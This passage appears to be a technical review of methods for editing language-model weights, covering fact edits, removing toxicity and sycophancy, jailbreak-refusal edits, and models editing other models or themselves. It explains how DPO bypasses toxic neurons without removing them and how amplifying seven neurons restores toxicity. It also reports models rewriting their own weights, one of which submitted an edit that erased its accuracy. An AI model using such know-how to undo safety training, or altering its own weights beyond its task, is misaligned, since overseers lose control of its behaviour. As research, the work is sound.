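| AlphaEdit | 12.31 | 0 | not stated | Yang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | 14.07 | 0 | A800 | Ren and colleagues |
| RLEdit | 0.58 | 0 | not stated | Yang and colleagues |
| UltraEdit | 0.22 | 0 | not stated | Yang and colleagues |
| LocFT-BF | 0.27 | 0 | not stated | Yang and colleagues |
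| LocFT-BF in a standard fine-tuning library | 0.04 | 0 | not stated | Yang and colleagues |
| Retrieval, 100 stored facts | 0.00 | 0.84 | A800 | Ren and colleagues |
| Retrieval, 1,000 stored facts | 0.00 | 0.92 | A800 | Ren and colleagues |

The retrieval system is Selective Contextual Reasoning, or SCR, which finds stored facts relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Ren and colleagues timed answers fixed at 50 tokens. The model edited with AlphaEdit took 0.83 seconds per query, while SCR took 1.67 seconds with 100 stored facts and only slightly longer, 1.75 seconds, with 1,000. Retrieving ten facts instead of one from the store of 1,000 raised the time only from 1.74 to 1.81 seconds. GPU memory stayed at about 31 gigabytes throughout.

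Ren and colleagues conclude that no method is fast at both making edits and answering queries. This holds for the methods they timed, but they did not time RLEdit, UltraEdit or LocFT-BF, which each take less than a second per edit and add no time to queries.

### How many queries pay for an edit

Retrieval saves time at each edit and loses some at each query, so weight editing becomes cheaper once the model has answered enough queries. For $N$ edits and $Q$ queries, AlphaEdit takes $14.07N + 0.83Q$ seconds in total. With 100 stored facts SCR takes $1.67Q$. Using the unrounded times, the two are equal at

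$$\frac{Q}{N} = \frac{14.07}{1.6745 - 0.8305} \approx 16.7 .$$

AlphaEdit thus takes less total time than SCR after about 17 queries per edit, or 1,670 queries for 100 edits. With 1,000 stored facts, this happens after 15.3 queries per edit, or about 15,300 in all. Queries unrelated to any edit also count, because SCR searches its store for every query.

The calculation leaves out preparation and treats a second of editing as equal to a second of answering. A company might prefer to spend the time editing overnight if that keeps users from waiting. The calculation also assumes the answers are equally good, but SCR was more accurate than AlphaEdit in the same tests.

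Faster editing almost removes the trade-off. At 0.27 seconds per edit, LocFT-BF would take less total time than retrieval after about one query for every three edits. The times come from two studies that may have used different GPUs, but even a tenfold error would raise this figure only to about three queries per edit. For learned editors, preparation takes far longer than the edits themselves. A day of training takes as long as the extra delay on about 94,000 SCR queries, and IBKE's three to seven days equal the delay on about 280,000 to 660,000 queries.

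## Changing behaviour instead of facts

ROME and its successors edit a fact through the key at the subject's last token. Behaviours such as toxicity (insults, threats and obscenity) and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) have no such key. A model can produce abuse after many different prompts, at any token and in many different words. To change a behaviour, researchers therefore look for what the unwanted outputs have in common, often one or more directions in the residual stream, and change how strongly the model writes along those directions.

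The resulting edit can look much like a fact edit. Let $v$ be a unit vector for the unwanted direction. Removing it from everything a down-projection writes gives

$$W' = (I - vv^{\top})W = W - v\,(W^{\top}v)^{\top},$$

which is also a rank-one change. The difference is in the row vector. ROME's row responds mainly to keys that resemble one subject's key, while the row $W^{\top}v$ responds to any key, in proportion to how much the matrix would have written along $v$.

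### ProFS: finding a toxic subspace

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) finds such directions by comparing pairs of sentences, one toxic and one not. Its method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), takes four steps at each layer it edits.

1. It runs the model on the pairs and records one vector per sentence. The vectors of the toxic sentences form the rows of $X^{+}$, the others form the rows of $X^{-}$, and ProFS computes the differences $T_0 = X^{+} - X^{-}$.
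2. It averages the rows of $X^{-}$ to get a vector $\mu$ and removes that direction from the differences, $T = T_0\left(I - \mu\mu^{\top}/\lVert\mu\rVert^2\right)$. This step is called centring.
3. It applies singular value decomposition, $T = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the differences they account for, and ProFS keeps the first few.
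4. It removes those directions from the down-projection, $W' = \left(I - \sum_i v_iv_i^{\top}\right)W$.

Uppaal and colleagues justify these steps by treating each sentence vector as a sum of four parts, for frequent words, toxicity, topic and noise. Suppose there is no noise and each of the other parts is a single number. Two harmless sentences have the vectors $(4,0,2)$ and $(4,0,-2)$, and their toxic partners have $(5,3,2)$ and $(6,1,-2)$. Subtracting each harmless vector from its toxic partner cancels the topic and leaves $(1,3,0)$ and $(2,1,0)$. The average harmless vector is $(4,0,0)$, so centring sets the first number to zero and leaves $(0,3,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The decomposition then returns the toxic direction $(0,1,0)$. Without centring it would return roughly $(0.53, 0.85, 0)$, and the edit would also remove part of what the model uses for frequent words.

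The same thing happens in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. The tokens closest to $\mu$ were commas, "and" and "the". After centring, the first two directions corresponded to swear words and the next two to topics such as politics, so Uppaal and colleagues removed only the first two. They measured toxicity with an automatic classifier that rated the model's continuations of 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text. When they skipped centring, the toxicity score fell from 48.0 to 9.9 percent, but perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. With centring, toxicity fell to 26.8 percent and perplexity rose only to 32.5.

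Those results come from editing layers 15 to 24. Editing layers 10 to 20 lowered toxicity to 32.0 percent, and editing layers 1 to 10 raised it to 74.6 percent. Uppaal and colleagues also edited one layer at a time and summed the changes in word probabilities. The total was almost the same as the change from editing all the layers together.

### How ProFS compares with preference training

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a common way to train a model on such pairs. It uses gradient descent to minimise

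$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_{W'}(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)}{P_{W}(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{P_{W'}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}{P_{W}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the preferred text gains probability relative to the original model and the rejected text loses it. The table gives toxicity in percent for GPT-2 medium, which scored 48.0 before training or editing. In the last three rows, Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels on some of the pairs.

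| Pairs | Labels swapped | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| 50 | none | 47.4 | 30.6 |
| 500 | none | 37.6 | 26.8 |
| 1,000 | none | 37.6 | 26.6 |
| 500 | 10% | 42.1 | 26.5 |
| 500 | 30% | 45.8 | 26.8 |
| 500 | 50% | 51.4 | 28.2 |

ProFS did better with 50 pairs than DPO did with 1,000. With 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO took 187. But ProFS raised perplexity by 1.5 to 3 points, while DPO left it almost unchanged.

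Swapped labels hardly affect ProFS because a swap turns a difference $t$ into $-t$, and the decomposition depends on the sum of the products $tt^{\top}$, in which the sign cancels. The result can still change slightly, since swaps also change which sentences enter $\mu$. The drawback is that ProFS deletes the axis along which the two sets of sentences differ, but because the sign cancels, it cannot use the labels to identify which end of the axis is the bad one.

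The argument that ProFS is a denoised DPO step starts from a simplified model with a single matrix $W$, in which the score of the next word $y$ is $w_y^{\top}Wx$. There $x$ is the vector for the text so far and $w_y$ is the word's output vector. The first DPO step then changes $W$ in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_i^{\text{good}}(x_i^{\text{good}})^{\top} - w_i^{\text{bad}}(x_i^{\text{bad}})^{\top}\right).$$

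The first DPO gradient is also an average of differences, but it still contains the frequent-word direction and the noise in each pair. DPO needs many pairs to average out the noise, whereas ProFS discards most of it by keeping only the strongest directions. In support, Uppaal and colleagues found that the ProFS subspace contained a far larger share of the first DPO gradient than of a random matrix, and that the gradient's share grew with the number of pairs.

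The measured overlap is better evidence than the derivation. In the formula, the sentence vectors are on the input side of $W$, but ProFS removes directions from the output of $W$. The derivation also covers only the first of many steps, and the later ones may matter.

### Removing a behaviour or going round it

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to train the same model on the same kind of pairs until it stopped improving, which took about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, a 54 percent drop, compared with 44 percent for ProFS. The two studies used different classifiers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the advantage of ProFS is mostly that it needs less data and runs faster.

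To find out what DPO had changed, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's last hidden states. They then looked for down-projection columns that point in the classifier's direction. Several of these columns promote swear words or insults. Subtracting just one of them (in layer 19) from the last hidden state lowered toxicity to 0.305.

DPO barely changed these columns, and every parameter of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic neurons activated less often, because tiny changes to many columns in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the patterns that activate them. To confirm this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the rows of seven toxic neurons in the trained model's first feed-forward matrix by ten, so that the neurons responded more strongly. Toxicity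 returned to 0.458, while perplexity stayed at 23.3.

DPO had therefore bypassed the behaviour without removing it, at least in this one small model. Lee and colleagues see this as an explanation for why people can so easily undo safety training. ProFS instead changes the columns themselves. An edited down-projection can no longer write along the deleted directions, however active its neurons are, so amplifying the toxic neurons in those layers would not restore that part of their output. But attention blocks and unedited layers can still write along those directions, and skip connections carry their output past the edited blocks. ProFS also leaves knowledge of the subject in place. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model edited with ProFS could still explain the history of a swear word.

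Later training can also bring back a removed behaviour without undoing most of the edit that removed it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models with a steering edit stored in their weights, after further fine-tuning had weakened the edit's effect on behaviour. It reports that fine-tuning reversed only 0.4 percent of the edit on average, and never more than 2 percent, even where the old behaviour had largely returned.

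### A column as a steering vector with a switch

Activation steering changes behaviour without touching the weights. While the model runs, it adds a fixed vector to the hidden states, usually the difference between average activations with and without the behaviour. A change to a down-projection column does something similar. The feed-forward output is $\sum_j k_jv_j$, so replacing $v_j$ with $v_j + \delta$ adds

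$$k_j\,\delta$$

to the residual stream. The column's change acts as a steering vector, and the neuron's activation $k_j$ sets its strength at each token. If the neuron is silent, nothing happens. In GPT-2, inactive neurons usually have slightly negative activations instead of zero, so a change to their columns enters the stream reversed and very weak. That is how DPO built its offset out of columns that had moved in the opposite direction. Steering and weight changes are still not interchangeable, since they can express different functions, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows.

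Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use this connection to convert steering vectors into weight edits. They compute a steering vector $v$ for every attention block and every feed-forward block. Each attention head's output matrix and each single down-projection column then counts as a separate component $W_i$, which receives the change

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v_i\,\hat k_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^{\top}v_i}{\lVert W_i^{\top}v_i\rVert}.$$

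The column vector $\hat v_i$, $v_i$ scaled to length one, makes the edit write only along $v_i$. Sun and colleagues choose the row vector so that the edit is strongest on inputs for which the component already writes most along $v_i$. They express this as maximising a correlation, and $W_i^{\top}v_i$ is a solution. The same row vector appears when a projection removes $v$ from a matrix. A projection corresponds to one negative value of $\lambda_i$, whereas Steer2Edit sets $\lambda_i$ separately for each component.

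That choice depends on $g_i$, the cosine between $v_i$ and the component's output for its average input:

$$\lambda_i = \begin{cases} (g_i - \tau)/(\rho - \tau) & \text{if } g_i > \tau \\ (g_i + \tau)/(\rho - \tau) & \text{if } g_i < -\tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold, and a larger $\rho$ makes the whole edit weaker. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.4$, a component with $g = 0.3$ is unchanged, one with $g = 0.45$ has $\lambda = 0.5$, and one with $g = -0.5$ has $\lambda = -1$. For a single column, the signs combine so that the neuron's average output always moves towards $v$.

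The next table gives results in percent. "Jailbreaks refused" is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses even when an attacker has added text designed to make it comply. The last two columns show average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions.

| Model and target | Target before | Target after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, jailbreaks refused | 49.9 | 88.2 | 35.5 | 28.0 |
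| Llama 2 70B, jailbreaks refused | 66.6 | 97.0 | 51.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, jailbreaks refused | 73.9 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, truthful answers preferred | 40.3 | 53.1 | 65.8 | 62.7 |

The side effects range from almost none in Qwen to the loss of nearly a third of the largest model's accuracy. The edited Llama 2 7B also refused 66.4 percent of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, up from 60.1 percent. Activation steering that caused about as many needless refusals stopped only 60.5 percent of the jailbreaks, so the edit was much more selective.

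Steer2Edit mostly changed a small number of attention heads to alter refusals and truthfulness, but to shorten reasoning it changed many feed-forward neurons across many layers. After these edits, the average length of Qwen3 4B's reasoning on a set of mathematics problems fell from 6,675 to 4,045 tokens.

Sun and colleagues also adapted AlphaEdit to the refusal task, but it had almost no effect. The edited Llama 2 7B refused 50.3 percent of jailbreaks. They attribute this to the null-space constraint, but their version of AlphaEdit changed only one down-projection, a third of the way up the model, while the successful edits were mainly in attention heads of later layers. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the constraint and how much to the location.

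### Subtracting two fine-tunes

Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, looks for a direction among the weights instead of the activations. To make a model less sycophantic, for example, one would fine-tune one copy on candid answers and another on flattering answers to the same questions. The edit adds a multiple of the difference to the original weights:

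$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\left(\theta_{\text{candid}} - \theta_{\text{flattering}}\right).$$

Both copies also learn the format and subject matter of the training questions. The subtraction should cancel much of this, as it cancels the topic in ProFS.

In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested the method on refusals. They trained both copies on the same harmful prompts, one to open with a refusal and the other to open with agreement. One version of the edit could change all the down-projections. The other, C-ΔΘ, could change only the columns that a gradient-based analysis had marked as important for refusal. These columns made up less than 5 percent of the model's parameters. The table shows the percentage of crime-related prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refused.

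| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 1.2 |
| Activation steering | 84.6 | 25.0 |
| Contrastive weight steering, all down-projections | 86.0 | 15.4 |
| C-ΔΘ | 83.6 | 2.6 |

Restricting the edit removed most of the needless refusals in this case, and the model's scores on general knowledge and school mathematics changed by about one point. The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. In three Gemma models, the two versions refused harmless crime-related prompts at nearly the same rate. On hate speech prompts, the unrestricted version was already selective. Neither version worked well on health advice in Gemma 3 12B, where C-ΔΘ refused only 14.2 percent of the prompts it should have refused.

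### Resisting harmful instructions without training

In October 2026, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, published an edit that needs neither fine-tuning nor a steering vector. It makes a model less willing to follow a particular kind of order, such as an order to lie. They wrote 25 questions in two versions, one asking for a false answer and one for a true answer, and ran the model on both. For each number $j$ that enters a weight matrix, they measured its average size under each kind of request, $n_j^{\text{lie}}$ and $n_j^{\text{true}}$, and gave each weight a score proportional to

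$$|W_{ij}|\left(n_j^{\text{lie}} - \frac{n_j^{\text{true}}}{r}\right).$$

With $r = 0.37$, a weight scores above zero only if its input is at least 2.7 times as large when the model is told to lie. The edit shrinks the highest-scoring 4 percent of weights in every attention and feed-forward matrix, sets them to zero or reverses their signs, depending on which works best on validation questions.

On one benchmark of instructions to lie, five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave honest answers 84.9 percent of the time after the edit, up from 63.0 percent. Activation steering reached 78.7 percent, and a system prompt asking for honesty reached 77.4 percent. The edit's lead over the best alternative was statistically significant in three of the five models. A separate edit to counter instructions to write sexist answers lowered the rate of such answers from 57.9 to 24.3 percent. Combining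 that edit with a prompt asking for fairness lowered the rate to 11.9 percent.

The edit worked well on single messages that phrased the order differently, but not reliably in longer conversations. In those conversations, the share of honest answers rose from 21.4 to 90.3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 58.4 to 51.3 percent in Falcon3 3B. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest that their edit, like DPO, may bypass the behaviour. The edit also did not reduce lies that a model tells because of an incentive instead of an order.

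Some of the side effects suggest that the edit weakens instruction-following more generally. Four models became 8 to 29 percentage points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, such as requests for fiction. When they didn't comply, they usually corrected the facts instead. In Llama, the edit against sexism also made the model more honest when it was told to lie, although the prompts used to build the edit were not about lying.

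### One example per behaviour

The experiments above mostly test an edit on prompts similar to those used to build it. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder task. The editing method gets one simple example of each behaviour to encourage, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", or to avoid, such as a sentence calling researchers coldhearted. All the tests use more complex text, for example a paragraph about Mauritius in which the model eventually has to name the capital.

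Each example comes with its own loss function, which may be designed to raise the probability of a word, lower it, or balance two words, such as "he" and "she" after "The nurse said". An edit succeeds if the model passes a threshold, such as giving the right capital at least 20 percent probability or a stereotype less than 0.1 percent. Hewitt and colleagues also limit damage in advance by rejecting any edited model whose loss on general text exceeds the original's by more than a fixed proportion. The limits they use range from 0.1 percent down to 0.001 percent, which would let a loss of 3 rise only to 3.00003.

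Under these rules, gains are small. Among methods for ordinary transformers, low-rank fine-tuning beat both full fine-tuning and MEMIT. Hewitt and colleagues did better with a Backpack, an architecture that stores several "sense vectors" for each word and adds them up to predict the next word. For each example, they tuned about 10 of its roughly 800,000 sense vectors. In one comparison, this raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points, while the next best method raised it by 0.3.

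They also transferred the gain to GPT-J without editing it. While both models ran, they added the change in the small Backpack's predictions to GPT-J's predictions. Under the strictest limit, this improved GPT-J's success rate by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for fine-tuning GPT-J itself, but it requires running extra models for every token.

### Data, layers and side effects

| Method | Data for the edit | Weights it changes | Examples of side effects |
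|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 500 to 6,000 pairs | All, each very slightly | Little change in perplexity |
| ProFS | 50 to 500 pairs | Down-projections in the upper layers | Perplexity 29.7 to 32.5 in GPT-2 medium |
| Steer2Edit | Model responses with and without the behaviour | Chosen heads and down-projection columns in any layer | Accuracy 35.5 to 28.0 percent in Llama 2 7B |
| Contrastive weight steering | Prompts with two opposite sets of answers | Down-projections, or under 5 percent of all parameters | Harmless prompts refused: 1.2 to 15.4 percent, or to 2.6 |
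| Harmful-instruction edit | 25 pairs of prompts | 4 percent of every attention and feed-forward matrix | General-knowledge score down 0.5 to 5.4 points (edit against sexism) |
| Canonical examples | One example per behaviour | About 10 sense vectors per example in a Backpack | Loss on general text up by at most 0.001 to 0.1 percent |

The figures for data leave out the examples needed to tune each method. ProFS needs them to decide how many directions to remove, and Steer2Edit needs them to set its thresholds. The 25 pairs used for the harmful-instruction edit are enough to score the weights, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also used half of each benchmark to choose the prompts and the strength of the edit. Anyone who wants to change a behaviour that has no benchmark would also have to write test questions for tuning.

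## Edits designed by other language models

In the methods described so far, researchers choose the formula for an edit in advance, and usually also choose the kind of matrix it changes. In weight-space programming, another language model makes these choices after examining the model it will edit. Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT introduced the term on 2 November 2026 in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. A strong model, which later papers call the editor, works in a Python session that holds a smaller model's weights. The editor can inspect and overwrite those weights and run the smaller model a limited number of times, but it cannot compute gradients or train.

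### Repairing a model that could not stop

The MIT team's main example is a repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On math problems, it tended to repeat the same passage until it ran out of tokens. In an early check, 85 of 96 answers reached the 32,768-token limit, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the post. The editor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had practice problems and 50 forward passes. It found a direction that the feed-forward blocks in layers 15 and 19 kept writing during the loops, and countered it by changing 131,072 weights, 0.016 percent of the model. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to Инк, a Russian business site.

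| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition-style problems | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93 | 33.1 |

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the published weights with the originals. In each of the two layers, 64 columns of the down-projection differ, and on those columns the change is

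$$W' = W - 6\,uu^{\top}W$$

for a unit vector $u$. With a coefficient of 1, this would be the projection that removes a direction from a matrix's output. A coefficient of 6 multiplies the component along $u$ by $1-6=-5$, so whatever the 64 neurons wrote along $u$ now enters the residual stream reversed and five times as large. These neurons write 40 to 56 percent more along $u$ in looping text than in text that finishes, so the correction is strongest during a loop.

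The repaired model still needs a high token limit. When Syed repeated the test with the MIT settings and counted only finished answers, the model scored 52.1 percent with the full 32,768 tokens, 27.5 percent with half that and 6.7 percent with about 4,000. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) also note in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

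### Removing a fault or adding an ability

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, a smaller Google model that rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8 to 7.7 percent. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that the model made ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra, which had no single local cause that an edit could remove. The MIT team concluded that an edit can remove an obstacle that keeps a model from using abilities it already has, but will not necessarily give it new abilities.

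Comparing Gemma with the Qwen model gives weak evidence, because they come from different families and Gemma is only a third the size. Syed provides better evidence from the Qwen model itself, which scores 41.0 percent on MATH-500 without any edit when its separate thinking phase is switched off. Most of the increase from 7.9 to 48.1 percent therefore recovers accuracy that the model already had in that mode.

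In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 editing sessions on the same model and a related model with 9 billion parameters, again with Astra as the editor. The table shows test scores in percent. An asterisk marks an edit that Astra discarded in favour of the original weights, which it did in six sessions.

| Test | 0.8B before | 0.8B after | 9B before | 9B after |
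|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8.35 | 37.80 | 97.70 | 97.35* |
| IFEval | 21.40 | 58.12 | 89.30 | 91.14 |
| SciBench, university science problems | 1.38 | 18.49 | 72.46 | 75.49 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 25.25 | 29.67 | 80.05 | 81.06* |

The larger model gained at most about three points on any test. It had no comparable fault, and on some tests it had little room to improve. Results on the small model also suggest a single shared fault, because the edit made for mathematics raised the SciBench score to 21.48 percent, above the 18.49 percent from the edit made for SciBench.

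Sessions with the same goal had very different results. In three mathematics sessions on the small model, Astra gained 29.45 points by changing 1,023 values, 5.00 points by changing about a million, and 27.30 points by changing about two million. Practice scores could also mislead Astra. The discarded mathematics edit to the 9B model had raised its score on practice problems from 54.7 to 84.4 percent.

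Editors can add an ability when they can write it down as a procedure. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write all the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without tools. The networks from three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307. Two language models then translated one of these networks back into ordinary code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra's networks averaged only 50 percent accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, a task whose rules nobody can state exactly. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82 percent, and training a network of the same shape gives 97 percent.

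In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a program that turns rules, demonstrations or labelled examples into weight changes. They report new capabilities in language, navigation and image recognition. Running the program again on a separately trained network worked, but copying the finished weight change to it did not. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested leading editors on 42 tasks. The editors could write small control networks, but could not yet patch language models or distinguish an impossible edit from a difficult one.

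### The same loops, repaired from different places

Syed also tested what ordinary training could do with an equally small edit. He had the unedited Qwen model solve practice problems with thinking switched off, kept its correct answers, and rewrote them as finished reasoning. For each weight, he summed the size of the gradient over this text, then trained only the weights with the largest sums. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The unedited model scores 15.4 percent at that limit.

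| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0 | – |
| 1,398 | 42.9 | 16.3 |
| 139,750 | 45.5 | 43.4 |

Training took between two and nine minutes, and fifty examples were enough. With 1,398 weights, whether the repair worked depended on which ones were chosen. Almost any choice of 139,750 weights worked, so an edit of that size, which is about the size of Astra's, is not necessarily precise.

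Of the 1,398 weights, 888 lie in four columns of attention output matrices in the first three layers. A change to a column acts as a steering vector whose strength depends on the activation that feeds the column. In these four columns that activation hardly varies from token to token, so the edit adds nearly the same vector at every token. Many networks have bias terms, trained constants added to a layer's output, but the linear layers of Qwen3.5 have none. Syed concludes that training created a bias from the most constant activations available.

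To test this, he trained an edit in the four columns alone, then removed it and added three fixed vectors to the unedited model instead, one per layer. The model solved 45.8 percent of 96 problems with the vectors, 42.7 percent with the edit, and 11.5 percent with neither. But this explains only part of the 1,398-weight edit. With only the edit's 888 weights inside the four columns changed, the model scores about 25 percent, and with only the other 510 changed, it scores about 33 percent.

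The constant push leaves fewer answers unfinished than Astra's edit, but more of its finished answers are wrong. With the full 32,768 tokens, the model with the 1,398-weight edit finishes 87.6 percent of its answers and gets 52.2 percent of those right. Astra's version finishes 67.8 percent and gets 76.8 percent of those right. Adding Syed's largest edit at half strength to Astra's raised the overall score to 62.2 percent and halved the number of tokens. Syed chose that strength from three values using the test problems themselves, but the quarter-strength version also beat Astra's edit by 7.7 points.

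*Keel* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to questions about images, on which Qwen3.5-0.8B and the 2B version also loop. An editor with few forward passes can't measure accuracy precisely, because the sampling error is about as large as a gain of a few points. *Keel* therefore gives Astra a summary of how the model fails on 512 practice questions and asks it to reduce the number of lost answers without a significant drop in accuracy. Several editors work independently. A separate program then tests their edits on 1,000 questions that none of them saw, and keeps the most accurate of the edits that clearly reduce the number of lost answers.

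Most of these editors changed attention output projections in the middle layers. In the 0.8B model, the selected edit removes half of a "loop direction" from the attention outputs of layers 8 to 22, with a separate direction for each layer. When the editor tested these directions, removing more of them reduced loops further, amplifying them caused more loops, and perpendicular directions of the same length did not have the same effect.

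Average accuracy on six image benchmarks rose from 48.2 to 56.1 percent in the 0.8B model and from 65.2 to 72.3 percent in the 2B model. Keel's edit produced only part of these gains. The 0.8B version builds on the MIT edit, which alone raises accuracy to 55.0 percent. The 2B version also uses budget forcing, which cuts off the reasoning near the token limit and prompts the model for an answer. Budget forcing without any edit raises accuracy to 71.3 percent.

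Fan and colleagues infer that the loops "live" in the attention outputs of the middle layers. But several quite different edits reduce loops in the same 0.8B model:

| Edit | Where it writes |
|---|---|
| Syed, core of the gradient-found edit | Attention outputs, layers 0–2 |
| Keel | Attention outputs, layers 8–22 |
| MIT | Feed-forward outputs, layers 15 and 19 |
| Hu and colleagues | Feed-forward output, layer 23 |

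As with edits to facts, a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fault originates. Keel's experiments with amplified and perpendicular directions are stronger evidence that its directions take part in the loops, but they don't show that the loops begin with them.

### A model that edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers let Qwen3.5-27B edit its own weights. The model had 20 forward passes per session and could compare its answers to the same problems with and without an edit. The framework tested each final edit once on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. Two of the three submitted edits significantly raised accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems, the better one from 57.2 to 63.8 percent.

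That simple edit adds 0.5 to one kind of parameter in every linear-attention layer. The parameter helps set how fast the layer's memory decays. With the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens, so the largest gain again came from helping the model finish its answers. Every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last one, so the results do not yet show a model building on its own earlier improvements.

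Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2B model made no edit, and the 4B model withdrew edits that had left it unable to solve anything. The 9B model added random noise to its weights and submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

The 27B model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues had overwritten eight rows of the down-projection in layer 30 with strong noise, which reduced accuracy from 58.5 percent to zero. The model calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight in each output matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than 163 in any other. The model then clipped the extreme values in the damaged matrix and in 19 undamaged ones, which restored accuracy to 33.0 percent. Clipping the damaged matrix alone would have restored it to 55.0 percent.

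### Writing a prompt's examples into the weights

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) tests whether an editor can make the examples unnecessary. The six tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and adding seven to a number. Each editor received 16 examples, the exact format of the test prompt, and 50 runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Without examples, that model scored 0.3 percent on the tasks.

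In most sessions, the editors measured how examples shift the residual stream at the prompt's last token and wrote that shift, $v$, into the weights. The neatest version uses a few nearly silent neurons. In this model, each feed-forward neuron has two input rows and multiplies their results, after passing one of them through the function $\mathrm{silu}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. The editor sets both rows to $\alpha k$, where $k$ detects the end of an "Input: … Output:" prompt, and sets the neuron's down-projection column to $v/(\alpha\,\mathrm{silu}(\alpha))$. If $t$ is the product of $k$ with the neuron's input, the neuron adds

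$$t\,\frac{\mathrm{silu}(\alpha t)}{\mathrm{silu}(\alpha)}\,v \;=\; t^2\,\frac{1+e^{-\alpha}}{1+e^{-\alpha t}}\,v .$$

This equals $v$ when $t=1$ and is at most 1 percent of $v$ when $t=0.1$, so the edit behaves like a steering vector that switches on only for prompts in the right format.

In finished sessions, the four editors averaged 88.5 to 93.0 percent. In-context learning scored 89.3 percent, and four kinds of fine-tuning on the same examples scored 86.5 to 88.2 percent. Counting unfinished sessions lowers one editor's average to 80.5 percent. The editors had an advantage because they already knew the tasks and often wrote extra examples. When Skianis and Likas allowed only the 16 given pairs, GPT-6 Astra fell to 81.0 percent and Gemini 4 Argon to 85.8 percent.

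How well the edits worked depended heavily on the prompt's format. When the same tasks appeared as questions and answers, the edits by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 13 percent. In-context learning kept 89 percent, and a rank-one update found by gradient descent kept 48 percent. Skianis and Likas then showed Astra four wordings and told it that it would be scored on all four.

| Test | Told of one wording (%) | Told of four (%) | In-context learning (%) |
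|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 93 | 84 | 89 |
| Average over the four wordings | 32 | 78 | 88 |
| Five further wordings | – | 20.9 | 79.9 |

The median edit grew from about 546,000 changed weights to 8.7 million. Astra had covered the wordings on its list but had not made the model recognise the task when it was worded differently. Fine-tuned models scored between 17.1 and 29.8 percent on the five further wordings, so this weakness is not limited to edits designed by language models.

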